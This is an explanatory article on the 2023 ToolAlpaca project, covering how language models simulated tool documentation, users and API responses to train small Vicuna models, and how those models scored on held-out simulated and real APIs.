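# ToolAlpaca's simulated tool environments and tests on unseen tools

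## What was ToolAlpaca built to find out?

ToolAlpaca (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a few thousand simulated examples, spread over many kinds of tool, could teach a small language model a general skill in using tools. Until then, only very large models had seemed to have this skill. Six researchers at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing trained small models on the examples, then tested them on tools that were not in the training data. In the simulation, language models played the user, the assistant and the tool itself, so no working service had to answer requests.

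### How a language model uses a tool

A language model only produces text. In *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 announcement of add-ons that connected ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI explained that this text can contain useful instructions but that another process has to carry them out. The outside service usually offers an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or an action from another. Weather services, currency converters and hotel booking systems have APIs. Researchers in this field use "tool" and "API" almost interchangeably.

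A developer puts the tool's documentation in the text the model reads. From that and the user's request, the model writes a call, which consists of a function's name and the values to pass to it. In OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a question about the weather in Boston becomes a call to a function named `get_current_weather`, with fields for a location and a temperature unit. The programmer Simon Willison explained in *Function calling and other API updates*, on the day of that release, that ordinary code runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The model may then write another call or, if it has enough information, answer the user.

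Tang and colleagues give an example with Currency Beacon, a real exchange-rate service. A business owner who has to invoice a client in Europe asks for the current rate from US dollars to euros and the average rate in July. The model writes a note that it needs both figures, then calls a function named `latest_get` with dollars as the base and euros as the target, which returns 0.91572671. For the second figure, it calls `historical_get` with the date July 1, 2023, which returns 0.91706262. It then reports both numbers to the user, but gives the second as the average for July when it is the rate on a single day. Both calls were well formed and returned rates, so a grader who checked only that the calls ran would have missed the mistake.

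The notes and calls in this exchange follow ReAct, a format that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *ReAct* for models that alternate between reasoning and acting. The model first writes a thought, which is free text and changes nothing outside the conversation. It then writes an action, here an API call, and receives the result as an observation. The cycle repeats until the model has a final answer. The model can use its thoughts to break a task into steps or work out what to do after an error. The thoughts also help a human reader see where a run went wrong.

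Many developers supplement prose documentation with an OpenAPI specification, a standard description of an API that both people and programs can read. According to the OpenAPI Initiative, the Linux Foundation project behind the standard, it lets them understand what a service can do without seeing its source code. A specification lists each function with its inputs, the form of its output and the errors it may return. One function of a public-holidays tool in ToolAlpaca's collection requires a country, optionally takes a year, and returns a list of holidays with their dates and types. The specification does not contain the holidays themselves. A real service looks them up in its own data, but a language model simulating the service has to supply them from what it learned in training or make them up.

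### Large and small models in mid-2023

Developers at the time had two ways of getting a model to write tool calls. One was to put the tools' documentation into the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and rely on what the model could already do. OpenAI's plugins worked this way. The documentation of whichever plugins a user had switched on went into the conversation, so one model could use Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram. The other way was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour so that its weights change.

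Prompting worked best with very large models, which belonged to companies. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *GPT4Tools*, criticized these models' cost and the closed data behind them. A small model, with roughly 6 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), was far cheaper to run and easier to study, but researchers had mostly fine-tuned such models on only a few tools. Toolformer, a system from earlier in 2023, had learned to use five: a question-answering system, a calculator, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Yang and colleagues compared existing systems and listed Toolformer as unable to use tools it hadn't been trained on.

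Yao and colleagues had already shown that a few thousand records could teach a fairly small model to work with a tool. They worked mainly by prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, but they also fine-tuned smaller versions of it on 3,000 ReAct records that had ended in correct answers. On a test of multi-step questions, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat every prompting method they tried on the version with 62 billion. But the tool was a simple Wikipedia interface with three commands, and it was the same one in training and in the test.

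A model trained on a calculator and a calendar can memorize how to call them without learning to read documentation. To call an unfamiliar API, it has to work from a description it has not seen before. Testing this ability requires held-out tools, which appear in the test but not in the training data. Tang and colleagues asked whether a compact model could learn tool use as a general ability from a small but varied set of examples, with no training on the particular tools it would later use.

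I would separate two claims here, though the project tested them together.

High scores on held-out simulated tools would support the claim that a small model is capable of the general skill. They would be weaker evidence that simulated examples are good enough to teach it, because language models would have written the tool responses in both the training data and the test.

### What the project took from Alpaca

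ToolAlpaca is named after Alpaca, the project it was modelled on. Alpaca used instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on a wide mix of instructions, each with a good reply, so that it learns to follow instructions in general. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) showed that this could be done cheaply. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and replies, and prompted a larger OpenAI model to produce more in the same style, a technique known as self-instruct. This gave them 52,000 examples for under $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on those examples took three hours and less than $100 of computing. When five of the researchers compared its answers blind with those of the larger model, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that this evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity, but the result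 still prompted many imitations.

Tang and colleagues cite Alpaca and LIMA, another 2023 project, as evidence that varied examples can give compact models a general ability to follow instructions. They hypothesized that varied examples could also give these models a general ability to use tools. Their dataset has 3,938 examples, far fewer than Alpaca's 52,000, but it covers 426 tools in 50 categories, including animals, jobs and news.

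The recipe needs some extra work before it can be applied to tools. An ordinary example is complete once the larger model has replied to the instruction, but an example of tool use also needs a response from the tool, and the assistant's next step depends on that response. According to Tang and colleagues, no broad, well-structured collection of tools was openly available, and realistic exchanges over several turns were laborious to construct. They had language models write both the tools' documentation and their responses, so they did not have to build or connect hundreds of services.

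Despite its name, ToolAlpaca fine-tuned versions of Vicuna, not Alpaca. Like Alpaca, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. A team from several universities had trained it on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training its larger version, with 13 billion parameters, cost around $300. Vicuna could therefore already hold a conversation before it was trained on ToolAlpaca's examples.

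The Vicuna team also helped to popularise the model judge, a language model that grades another model's work. They put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, score the answers. They called this "not yet a rigorous approach" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code. The method still spread quickly. By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed GPT-4's grades alongside ratings from 42,000 anonymous human votes.

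ToolAlpaca also uses GPT-4 as its judge, but defines the judge's role more tightly. The judge receives the API's documentation, the task, a standard answer and the model's solution, and it marks the calls and the final response separately as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The standard answer is a firmer basis for grading than general impressions of quality, but the judge still has to decide how far a solution may depart from it.

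### Two versions of the paper, and its neighbours

The paper exists in two versions, and accounts of ToolAlpaca can differ depending on which one they draw on. The first, from June 2023, tested the models only on simulated tools, and people graded the results. The September 2023 revision added tests on real APIs and the model judge. Both versions used simulated training examples.

Several other groups were working on the same problem within a few months of one another. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had engineers build 73 working APIs and had people annotate 314 test dialogues. But they too used language models to produce their training data, which cost about $0.10 a dialogue, compared with $8 for one annotated by hand. In *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a LLaMA model to write calls to 1,645 machine-learning APIs. They graded each call by comparing its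 structure with a reference, without running it.

GPT4Tools, which came out days before ToolAlpaca, came closest to addressing the same question. Yang and colleagues trained small models on 23 image tools and tested them on eight others left out of training. Training raised one model's success rate on the unseen tools from zero to 78.6%, compared with 91.5% for a version of GPT-3.5. The model was OPT-13B. Tang and colleagues' description of general tool use in compact models as largely unexplored therefore needs some qualification, because Yang and colleagues had already shown that a small model could manage new tools of a familiar kind. ToolAlpaca's contribution was to cover a broader range of tools, which had little in common beyond being APIs that exchange text.

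In July 2023, Qin, Liang and colleagues released *ToolLLM*, a much larger project that used real tool responses instead of simulated ones. They collected 16,464 APIs from a commercial marketplace and recorded what the services returned. Their comparison of datasets lists ToolAlpaca as having no real-world APIs and no real calls, whereas Tang and colleagues describe more than 400 real-world tool APIs. The two descriptions can be reconciled because ToolAlpaca's tools take their names and short descriptions from a public list of existing APIs, but language models wrote the detailed documentation and every response in the training data.

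As of December 2026, newer models have long surpassed Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but ToolAlpaca remains interesting for its method, versions of which researchers still use. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (April 2026) trains models to call tools with the help of a free model with as few as 8 billion parameters, which generates the tasks, simulates both the user and the tools, and evaluates the results.

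## How does a one-line API listing become a simulated tool?

Every tool in ToolAlpaca began as one row of a table in public-apis, a list on the code-hosting site GitHub of free services for software developers to build on. Each row gives an API's name, a link (usually to its documentation), a short description and three technical details, such as whether callers need a key. Tang and colleagues took names, descriptions and categories from the list and had language models write everything else.

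According to Bertrand (2022), in *Public APIs situation*, Todd Motto started the Public APIs list in 2015 and recruited volunteers, including Bertrand, to maintain it the following year. By 2022 the list had more than 1,400 entries, from personal side projects to the services of the largest technology companies. APILayer, a company that sells its own APIs, owned the list by then, and Bertrand spends most of the post complaining about its attempts to advertise them there. The list's contributor guidelines limit each description to 100 characters.

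Tang and colleagues illustrate their method with a holidays service. Its full description in the list's *Calendar APIs* table is "Data on national, regional, and religious holidays via API". The row also shows that callers need a key, but not which functions the service has, what inputs they take or what their output looks like.

### From nine words to a specification

Tang and colleagues drew 500 entries at random. For each one, ChatGPT first expanded the description into an introduction to the tool's features. According to its introduction, the holidays tool can return a country's holidays with their dates, descriptions and types. It can also explain a particular holiday's history, purpose and traditions, and find the holidays in a given year, month or day. None of this is in the listing, so ChatGPT had to guess it from the description and what it had learned about such services in training.

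Next, ChatGPT divided the features into functions and described what each one takes and returns. The holidays tool got three functions. `getHolidays` requires a country and can also take a year, `searchHoliday` finds holidays by keyword, country and date range, and `getHolidayDetails` returns a holiday's history and traditions. Tools in the finished collection have about five functions each.

ChatGPT then turned the functions into an OpenAPI specification. The prompt for this step contains the API's name, its description, the new list of functions and a link to the service's website. It doesn't include the text of the page, so the real documentation never entered the process.

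The rest of the prompt required ChatGPT to explain the purpose of every input in the specification, list the permitted values where appropriate, and define the form of each response, including its fields and status codes (numbers that indicate whether a request succeeded). Many functions need an internal ID that no user would know, so a related search or list function had to return it. An assistant can therefore call any function without getting an ID from outside the tool.

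*Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared ToolAlpaca with ToolBench, a dataset that Qin, Liang and colleagues built from real APIs, and found ToolAlpaca's documentation clearer and more uniform. This makes it easier to generate correct examples, but it also gives a small model less practice with the less clear and less consistent documentation that real services often have.

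### The user, the assistant and the tool

Once the documentation was ready, language models simulated conversations by playing three roles. ChatGPT, as the user, read the tool's name, description and functions, then wrote ten requests of one or two sentences each. Tang and colleagues asked it to mix questions, commands and first-person statements, to vary its verbs, and to use concrete names from fields such as sport or entertainment instead of placeholders. They also told it not to mention the API by name and to prefer requests that needed several calls.

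The simulated user wrote its requests with the function list in view and was instructed to stay within it, so the requests tend to fit the tools closely. Most people who ask an assistant for help don't know what functions its tools contain. If the assistant found that a request was missing something, ChatGPT, as the simulated user, read the conversation so far and replied with a specific answer. If the assistant needed a file, ChatGPT made up the contents.

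Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the assistant because ChatGPT, which they treat as a separate model, had sometimes strayed from the required output format in early trials. The assistant worked in the ReAct format and was told to make nothing up and to take every input from the user. When it lacked a required value, it could call `getDetails`, a special function for asking the simulated user a question.

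In the notes to their released data, Tang and colleagues name three sources for the observations the assistant received after its calls. The simulated user answered calls to `getDetails`. Ordinary Python code ran the format check and returned an error if a call was malformed. Other calls went to the tool executor, the language model that simulates the tool, formatted like the network requests that real services receive.

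In the holidays example, the user asks for the holidays in Japan next year. The assistant writes a thought saying it needs the list for 2024, then calls `getHolidays` with "Japan" as the country and 2024 as the year. The executor returns status code 200, which means success, and a list of holidays, which the assistant gives to the user in its final answer. A language model generated the whole exchange, including the dates.

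### What the tool executor had to work with

Tang and colleagues also used ChatGPT to simulate the API. They instructed it to check each request against the specification, respond in the specified format with realistic data, and return a suitable error when a request was faulty. If a request set no limit on the number of results, ChatGPT had to return at least three.

A few months earlier, *ChatGPT Prompt Patterns for Improving Code Quality, Refactoring, Requirements Elicitation* (2023) had recommended the same technique to software developers as an "API Simulator" prompt. Developers could paste in a specification and try out an API before anyone had built it, so that they could find omissions and awkward design early. Made-up data is good enough for that, because the developer is testing the interface and knows that the data is fake. In ToolAlpaca, the assistant treats the same kind of response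 as fact and bases its answer on it.

The executor's prompt has slots for the API's name, its specification and the current request, but none for a database. This may do little harm for Japanese holidays, which appear many times in a language model's training data. For other requests, the model has nothing to draw on. Iskander and colleagues quote one from the corpus in which a user on the way to Lansdowne Park gives a latitude and longitude and asks for the bus stops within 300 metres. Without a map, the executor can only invent some stops. The example may still be useful for training, because a small model can learn from it how to pass coordinates to a function and report the result.

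The prompt also seems to leave out earlier calls, so the executor apparently received each request on its own. The template for the simulated user's follow-up answers has a slot for the interaction history, but the executor's template doesn't. The commands that Tang and colleagues published with their code also start the simulator as a separate program from the one that runs the conversations, which suggests the same thing.

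This is a problem for stateful tools, whose later responses should depend on earlier calls. In another request that Iskander and colleagues quote, a user wants to replace the old email address on a profile with a new one. If the assistant makes the change and then fetches the profile to confirm it, the executor, which has no record of the change, has to invent a profile, so the new address will appear only by luck. The same problem can arise with tools that only look things up. If a search returns an invented ID and the assistant requests the details for that ID, the executor has to produce a matching record without access to the search.

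The published commands turn on a cache for generating the training data and for the simulated tests, and leave it off for real APIs. Tang and colleagues don't explain how it works, but a cache normally stores the response to a request and returns it when the same request comes again. That would save money and stop a tool from giving different responses to the same request. It wouldn't help the tool keep track of changes, and could even introduce errors. If a user of a booking system listed the bookings, cancelled one and listed them again, the cache would return the original list.

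The simulated tools' lack of memory matters less in short conversations, because a tool that is called only once cannot return inconsistent results. Nearly two-thirds of the examples in ToolAlpaca contain a single call, so the problem is smaller for this corpus than it would be for a test of multi-step bookings or account changes.

### The invented holidays service and the real one

The company Abstract runs the listed service and publishes its own documentation for it, *Public Holidays API*. Comparing that documentation with the version ChatGPT wrote shows how accurately ChatGPT guessed. Abstract may have revised the page since 2023, although its sample response is from that year.

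| | Simulated tool | Real service |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | `getHolidays`, `searchHoliday`, `getHolidayDetails` | One, which lists holidays |
| Key | Not among the inputs of `getHolidays` | Required |
| Country | Any text; the example uses "Japan" | A two-letter code, such as "JP" |
| Date | Optional year in `getHolidays` | Year, month and day, all required on free plans |
| Background on a holiday | History, purpose and traditions | A short description, often blank in the sample |
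| Search by keyword | Yes | No |

ChatGPT got the central function right. The real service returns a country's holidays with names, dates and types, and it accepts a year. However, two of the three invented functions have no counterpart in the real service, and the call in the paper's example would fail if sent to Abstract because it lacks an API key and gives a country name instead of a country code.

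On the free plan, each request must specify a year, a month and a day, so it covers a single date. A list for all of 2024 would take 366 requests, and Abstract allows one per second, subject to a quota. A program that exceeds either limit gets an error. Restrictions like these are a large part of working with real services, and nobody could infer them from a nine-word description.

The real and simulated tools also differ in how they handle empty results. If a country has no holidays in the period, Abstract returns a success code with an empty list, and a good assistant has to recognize this as an answer, not a failure. The simulated tool had instructions to return at least three results whenever a request set no limit. ToolAlpaca does include some errors for missing data, but the instruction pushes the executor towards returning results.

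Iskander and colleagues classify ToolAlpaca's APIs as synthesized with GPT, and the holidays tool supports this. That may not matter much for the project's main purpose, since a model can practise working from unfamiliar documentation on an invented tool. But the practice is easier than using a real service in one respect, because the executor writes its responses from the specification, so the tool generally behaves as documented. A real service can depart from its documentation, and an assistant trained in the simulation will have had little experience of that.

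### What was left after filtering

Tang and colleagues removed tools that might take or return anything other than text, such as images. They also discarded conversations that took more than five steps, contained no relevant function call or had output that a program could not parse. A script can check conversations for all three problems without judging whether the assistant solved the task.

Of the 500 tools, 426 remained. The assistant makes one function call in 2,512 of the 3,938 examples and more than one in the other 1,426. The average is 1.66 steps per example, so if each step is one call, the examples with more than one call average just under three. According to Iskander and colleagues, a task requires only one or two calls, so some of the additional steps are probably retries or questions to the user.

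The tasks are short, averaging 23 words for the request and 36 for the final answer. Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for requests that needed several calls, but it mostly wrote simple ones. The researchers deliberately kept conversations that included errors, such as the assistant choosing a function that didn't exist or passing a value of the wrong type. A small model can learn from these conversations how to read an error message and try again.

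### How many of the examples are correct?

In the September 2023 revision of the paper, one annotator reviewed 100 random examples. The annotator judged 88% of the requests solvable with the tool provided and 92% of the executor's responses effective. The assistant's calls and final answer were correct in 80% of the examples. The June version reported the same three percentages, but in that version Tang and colleagues took the 80% from GPT-3.5's score on their separate test tasks.

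The 92% is best understood as a measure of plausibility, meaning that the responses looked like something the API could return. The June version presents it as a measure of how precisely the executor mimicked actual tools, but the paper doesn't report comparing the simulated responses with the real services' responses to the same requests. For two of the holidays tool's three functions, such a comparison would be impossible because the real service doesn't have them.

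If the 80% holds across the corpus, nearly 800 of the 3,938 examples contain a wrong call or a wrong answer. Because the sample had only 100 examples, the true rate of correct examples could reasonably be anywhere from 71% to 87%, which would mean between about 500 and 1,100 faulty ones. Some of the faults come from the simulated user's requests. The annotator found 12 of the 100 requests unsolvable, and if the assistant failed on all of those, it got 80 of the remaining 88 right.

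Errors in the assistant's part of an example also do more damage than errors in the tool's responses. Tang and colleagues' training instructions specify that the model should learn only from the assistant's thoughts, actions and inputs. It reads the tool's responses but does not learn to reproduce them. An invented holiday date in a response therefore does little direct harm, but a call with the wrong country teaches the model to make that mistake.

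Iskander and colleagues found the most errors in the calls. They used ChatGPT to check the roughly 4,200 examples in their copy of the training data against six criteria. Three covered whether the request was specific enough, coherent and solvable with the tools. The other three covered whether the calls had the right values, were sufficient and were all necessary. ChatGPT flagged 44.8% of examples for at least one error. It flagged 33.1% for wrong, missing or invented values, and 12.7% as unsolvable, close to the annotator's 12%.

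On 50 examples that the researchers had labelled by hand, the checks caught 90% of the faulty ones, but about a quarter of the examples they flagged were fine. Correcting for both kinds of mistake lowers the estimated share of faulty examples from 44.8% to around 37%, still well above the 20% from the original review. Part of the gap comes from a stricter standard, since Iskander and colleagues also counted an unnecessary call or a disjointed request as a fault.

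Their standard is arguably too strict in counting "Please generate an invoice for my freelance work and send it to my client" as a request without enough detail. It lacks an amount and a client's name, but ToolAlpaca's assistant could call `getDetails` to ask for them. Such an example might teach a model to ask for missing details, but it would be a bad example if the assistant made them up. In one case from the data Iskander and colleagues studied, a user wants the weather for a specific location without naming it, and the call contains "San Francisco". A simulated tool would respond to that call with a plausible forecast, and nothing in the rest of the conversation would reveal the mistake.

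ToolBench uses real APIs, but the same checks flagged 84% of its examples, nearly twice the rate in ToolAlpaca. Iskander and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ToolBench's tasks can need up to five calls and because unclear documentation caused the model that generated the data to make mistakes.

To see whether the errors affected training, Iskander and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on different selections from ToolAlpaca and tried each version on the project's 100 simulated test tasks. The model passed 48% of the tasks after training on 2,000 random examples, 54% after training on 2,000 examples that had met all six criteria, and 56% after training on the full, unfiltered set. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so all of these differences could be due to chance. But the model trained on the full set, which includes hundreds of faulty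 examples, did no worse than the one trained on a clean selection half the size, which suggests that the errors did no serious damage.

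## How did the trained models do on simulated tools they had not seen?

Training on the simulated examples raised the larger model's score on ten held-out tools from 32% to 80% when people graded the answers, and from 16% to 70% when GPT-4 did. That brought it close to GPT-3.5, the model whose solutions it was trained to imitate. The gains are far too large to be due to chance. But the test tools came from the same process as the training tools, so they differed less from them than "unseen" might suggest.

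### Three passes through the examples

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Vicuna, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model went through the 3,938 training examples three times in batches of 128, with one weight update per batch, for a total of only about 92 updates.

In fine-tuning, a model tries to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) of an example from the tokens before it. The training program measures how badly it does with a quantity called the loss, then changes the weights to reduce it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, reproduces the project's instructions, which count the loss only on the assistant's thoughts, actions and action inputs. In symbols,

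L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the positions t in A,

where xₜ is the token at position t and A is the set of positions that hold the assistant's thoughts, actions and inputs. If the loss also covered the tool's responses, the model might later make one up instead of waiting for the tool.

The same instructions limit each example to 2,048 tokens, including the tool's documentation, the request and the whole exchange. That limit is manageable for invented tools with about five functions each.

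### The first results, graded by hand

The simulated subset has 100 tasks, about ten for each held-out tool. Tang and colleagues made them with the same pipeline as the training data, then removed the requests that the tools couldn't satisfy. This makes the scores easier to interpret, since a perfect assistant could get 100%. It also means the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognize an impossible request, although about one in eight training requests was impossible.

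The model being tested replaced GPT-3.5 as the assistant. A language model still simulated the tool by writing a response to each call.

For the June 2023 version of the paper, people graded the results by two measures. Procedure accuracy required the model to call the right functions with the right parameters and make no incorrect or redundant calls. Overall accuracy also required a satisfactory final answer.

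| Measure | Model size | Vicuna (before training) | ToolAlpaca (after training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure accuracy | 7B | 27% | 79% |
| Procedure accuracy | 13B | 40% | 81% |
| Overall accuracy | 7B | 23% | 76% |
| Overall accuracy | 13B | 32% | 80% |

After training, the models nearly always gave an acceptable answer when they had made the right calls. Model size mattered less than one might expect, as the two trained models scored only four points apart.

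GPT-3.5 scored 82% for procedure accuracy and 80% overall, the same overall score as ToolAlpaca-13B. Tang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as about ten times larger. A tie on 100 tasks is weak evidence of equal ability, because each 80% score has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The test also uses few tools, so trouble with one tool's documentation can make a model fail ten tasks at once. The test is therefore better evidence of how models handle new requests than of how they handle new tools.

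### GPT-4 takes over the grading

In the September revision, GPT-4 graded each solution against a standard answer written by a person. The standard answer lists only the correct calls, with their function names and parameters. For the request about Japanese holidays in 2024, it would be a single call to `getHolidays` with "Japan" and 2024.

The grading prompt allows some departures from this list. An assistant may retry after an error, call `getDetails` to ask the user for more information, or choose its own values for parameters that the request didn't mention. But its solution must include every step in the standard answer, with necessary parameters that are consistent with that answer, and it may not make random calls to unrelated functions. GPT-4 writes an analysis before it gives its verdicts on the calls and the final response.

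The standard answer doesn't include a final response to compare against, so GPT-4 has to judge whether the assistant accurately summed up what happened and gave the user a reasonable reply. If the simulated tool returns a made-up holiday and the assistant reports it, the response can count as correct. I think this is a fair test of the assistant, which can't know the holiday is made up, but the score doesn't measure how often a user would have received true information.

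By GPT-4's grades, the 13B Vicuna model scored 16% before training and 70% after it, while GPT-3.5 scored 75%. All three scores are lower than in June, and Vicuna's score before training is half what it was. Training raised the score by 54 points, slightly more than the 48 in June. The trained model tied with GPT-3.5 in June and now trails it by five points, though a gap that small could easily be chance with 100 tasks.

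### Do GPT-4 and the human graders agree?

Tang and colleagues also had people grade solutions for the revised paper, and they took the results as support for using GPT-4 as a grader. However, people gave the 7B model a score of 73%, while GPT-4 gave it 60%.

On the same 100 solutions, a 13-point difference means that the graders disagreed about at least 13 of them. The number is higher if GPT-4 also accepted some solutions that people rejected. Even matching totals would not have proved agreement, since two graders can each pass 70 solutions but disagree about which ones. A proper check would require comparing the verdicts task by task.

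The trained 7B model beats every untrained score in both versions of the paper, whoever does the grading, so the disagreement doesn't change the main result. But it does affect whether small models can be called "comparable" to GPT-3.5. The 7B model was four points behind GPT-3.5 in June, when people did the grading, and 15 points behind in September, when GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 may have been stricter because its instructions require it to judge by the standard answer, whereas a person might accept an unexpected approach that gets the user what they asked for.

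### What the training fixed

For the June version, Tang and colleagues counted the errors that the 13B model made before and after training. One task can contain several.

| Error | Vicuna-13B | ToolAlpaca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Output that the program could not parse | 18 | 3 |
| Wrong action | 21 | 3 |
| Redundant action | 37 | 1 |
| Incorrect input | 15 | 9 |
| Invented input | 7 | 10 |
| Unacceptable final answer | 35 | 4 |

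The biggest change was that redundant actions almost disappeared. Tang and colleagues noticed that Vicuna could already identify the key function in most tasks before training, so much of what it learned was how to write a call in the required format, stop when it had what it needed, and report the result. These skills are useful, and 92 adjustments to the weights could plausibly teach them. Some of the untrained model's failures may also have been fairly harmless, because a task counted as failed if the model made an unnecessary call, even if the user got a good answer.

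Training did much less to correct the values that the model put into its calls. Incorrect and invented inputs together fell only from 22 to 19, and they make up nearly two-thirds of the remaining errors. These counts somewhat understate the improvement. When Vicuna wrote something that the program couldn't parse, no value reached a tool, so the trained model had more chances to pass a bad one.

Invented inputs rose from seven to ten. An increase this small could be chance, but it may also come from the training data. Iskander and colleagues' checks flagged a third of the examples for wrong, missing or invented values, and a model trained on such examples may learn to guess a missing value when it should ask the user.

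The human graders could mark an input that the assistant had invented, but the assistant would often get no sign of the mistake, because the tool executor can generate a plausible response to a made-up value.

### Ten tools or four hundred

Tang and colleagues hypothesized that training on a variety of tools would teach a general skill. To test this, they trained models on equal numbers of examples but varied how many tools the examples came from. The overall score was 51% with ten tools and 70% with 400.

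This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the main result, because the amount of training data stayed the same. The model trained on 400 tools had far fewer examples of each but still did better on new tools. The 19-point difference is also larger than chance would normally produce with 100 tasks, although a different set of ten tools might have given a somewhat different score.

I find the 51% just as interesting. The 70% matches the 13B model's score in the main test. If this test used the same model, the score before training was 16%, and examples from just ten tools produced about two-thirds of the total gain. This fits the error counts. A model can learn the format and when to stop from almost any set of tools, and variety then helps it handle unfamiliar documentation.

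### A test from another project

Tang and colleagues also tried their model on the test set from GPT4Tools, Yang and colleagues' project on image tools. The model succeeded in 83.7% of cases, compared with 78.6% for the specially trained OPT-13B and 91.5% for GPT-3.5 on that project's unseen tools.

The comparison is approximate, partly because the models were trained from different base models and Tang and colleagues left out 50 of the 652 cases. Even if their model had failed all 50, it would still have scored about 77%.

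The model scored 83.7% with image-handling tools, a kind that ToolAlpaca's filter was meant to keep out of its training data. Another research group had also chosen the tools and assembled the tasks. Merely learning the patterns of ToolAlpaca's own pipeline would therefore not easily explain the score.

### In what sense were the ten tools unseen?

A tool-use test can be new to a model in at least five ways, and ToolAlpaca's simulated test covers only some of them.

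| What could be new | In the simulated test |
|---|---|
| The instruction | New |
| The tool | New, though similar tools may be in the training data |
| The category of tool | Familiar in nearly all cases |
| The author of the documentation | The same: ChatGPT |
| The source of the responses | The same: a language model playing the tool |

The entry for categories follows from the paper's counts. Tang and colleagues counted 51 categories in the public list of APIs, and their corpus covers 50 of them. A held-out tool from that list could therefore be in an unfamiliar category only if it came from the missing one.

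Similar tools are a more serious concern. Tang and colleagues held out tools that were not in the training toolset, but a held-out tool could still closely resemble a training tool with a different name. The public list has many similar tools, including at least six services for public holidays and many currency converters. Roughly 30% of the list's entries ended up in the corpus. If one of the six holiday services were held out and each of the others had a 30% chance of being included, the probability that at least one of them was in the training data would be over 80%.

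The way the documentation was made probably makes related tools even more alike. Two real holiday services may have different functions and parameters because different companies designed them. ChatGPT worked from their one-line descriptions, which are often nearly the same, so it could easily have given both a `getHolidays` function that takes a country and a year. The second tool would then contain little that was new to a model trained on the first.

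Qin and colleagues handled this more carefully in ToolLLM by testing their model separately on new instructions for tools it had trained on, new tools from familiar categories, and tools from categories absent from training. Separate scores show where performance drops. A model that does well with new instructions but badly with new tools has probably memorized its tools. If it fails only on new categories, it has learned something that applies only within a field.

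ToolAlpaca's main test pairs new instructions with new tools and gives a single score. Without a matching set of new instructions for the training tools, we can't tell how much performance the model lost because the tools were unfamiliar. The loss may have been close to zero, which would be impressive if the new tools were very different from the training tools, but less so if they were near-copies.

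### OpenAI's models in almost every role

ChatGPT wrote the documentation and the requests, and simulated the tools. GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions that the small models were trained on, and was also the model they were compared with. In the revision, GPT-4 graded the results. Parts of the evaluation are circular because all of these models came from OpenAI.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weakened most, because ToolAlpaca-13B had been trained on thousands of GPT-3.5's own solutions to the same type of task that the test used. It could therefore match GPT-3.5 on the test without being as capable overall. Supporting the broader claim that the two models were comparable at using tools would require tests with tasks and documentation from another source.

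The documentation and the responses have a similar problem. ChatGPT wrote both in the same style for the test as for training, even when the tool was new. An evaluation like this can't separate the small models' skill at reading documentation from their familiarity with ChatGPT's style.

GPT-4, as the judge, may have favoured solutions in the style of GPT models. This could explain the 7B model's larger deficit under GPT-4, but the same deficit could arise if GPT-4 was strict with every model and the 7B model made more borderline mistakes. The trained models had also learned to write like GPT-3.5, so any such preference should have helped them too.

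People reduced this circularity by writing the standard answers, so GPT-4 did not determine which calls a task required. In June, people also did all of the grading. The comparison between each model and its untrained version is also much less vulnerable to these problems, because both were tested with the same tools, tasks and graders. Tang and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that training helped, but weak evidence that it produced a model equal to GPT-3.5.

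## Did the results carry over to real APIs?

The results mostly carried over. In a test on eleven real APIs, Vicuna-13B completed 12.3% of the tasks, and ToolAlpaca-13B, the model trained from it, completed 61.4%. Its score was 8.6 points lower than on simulated tools, but the two tests used different tools, and both were too small to show whether real APIs were harder for it.

### Eleven services for looking things up

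Tang and colleagues added the real subset to the September 2023 revision of the paper to see how much their simulated data differed from real data. It has 114 tasks, about ten for each API. Nager.Date lists public holidays, Fruityvice has data on fruit, CurrencyBeacon gives exchange rates and weatherstack reports the weather. Two other services cover airports, one is a dictionary, and WolframAlpha answers a wide range of factual questions. The remaining three return Chuck Norris jokes, useless facts and pictures of cats.

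Judging by their descriptions, all of these services only provide information, so the real subset doesn't test stateful tools such as booking systems. The simulated subset does include stateful tools, such as Auth0, which handles logins and permissions, and Apache Superset, whose API manages a company's dashboards and data sources. Mistakes with the real versions of those two could do damage, which is a good reason not to test an experimental model on them.

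Both subsets have a holiday service and a source of currency data, but they share no tools. A difference between a model's two scores could therefore come from the real responses or from task difficulty. To separate these effects, researchers would have to run the same tasks against real and simulated versions of the same tools, as *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) later did for newer simulators.

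### Awkward names, access keys and long responses

ChatGPT gave its invented functions tidy names like `getHolidays`. In the real APIs, Nager.Date's function for listing holidays is called `PublicHolidayPublicHolidaysV3`, and weatherstack's function for current weather is `current_get`. These two names look as if software generated them from the services' specifications. The model has to work out from the documentation which function it needs, then copy the name exactly.

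In one run that Tang and colleagues show in full, the model looks up Australia's 2023 public holidays by calling the Nager.Date function with "AU" as the country code. The simulated holidays tool had accepted "Japan" as a country, so the model could follow a stricter convention when the documentation required one.

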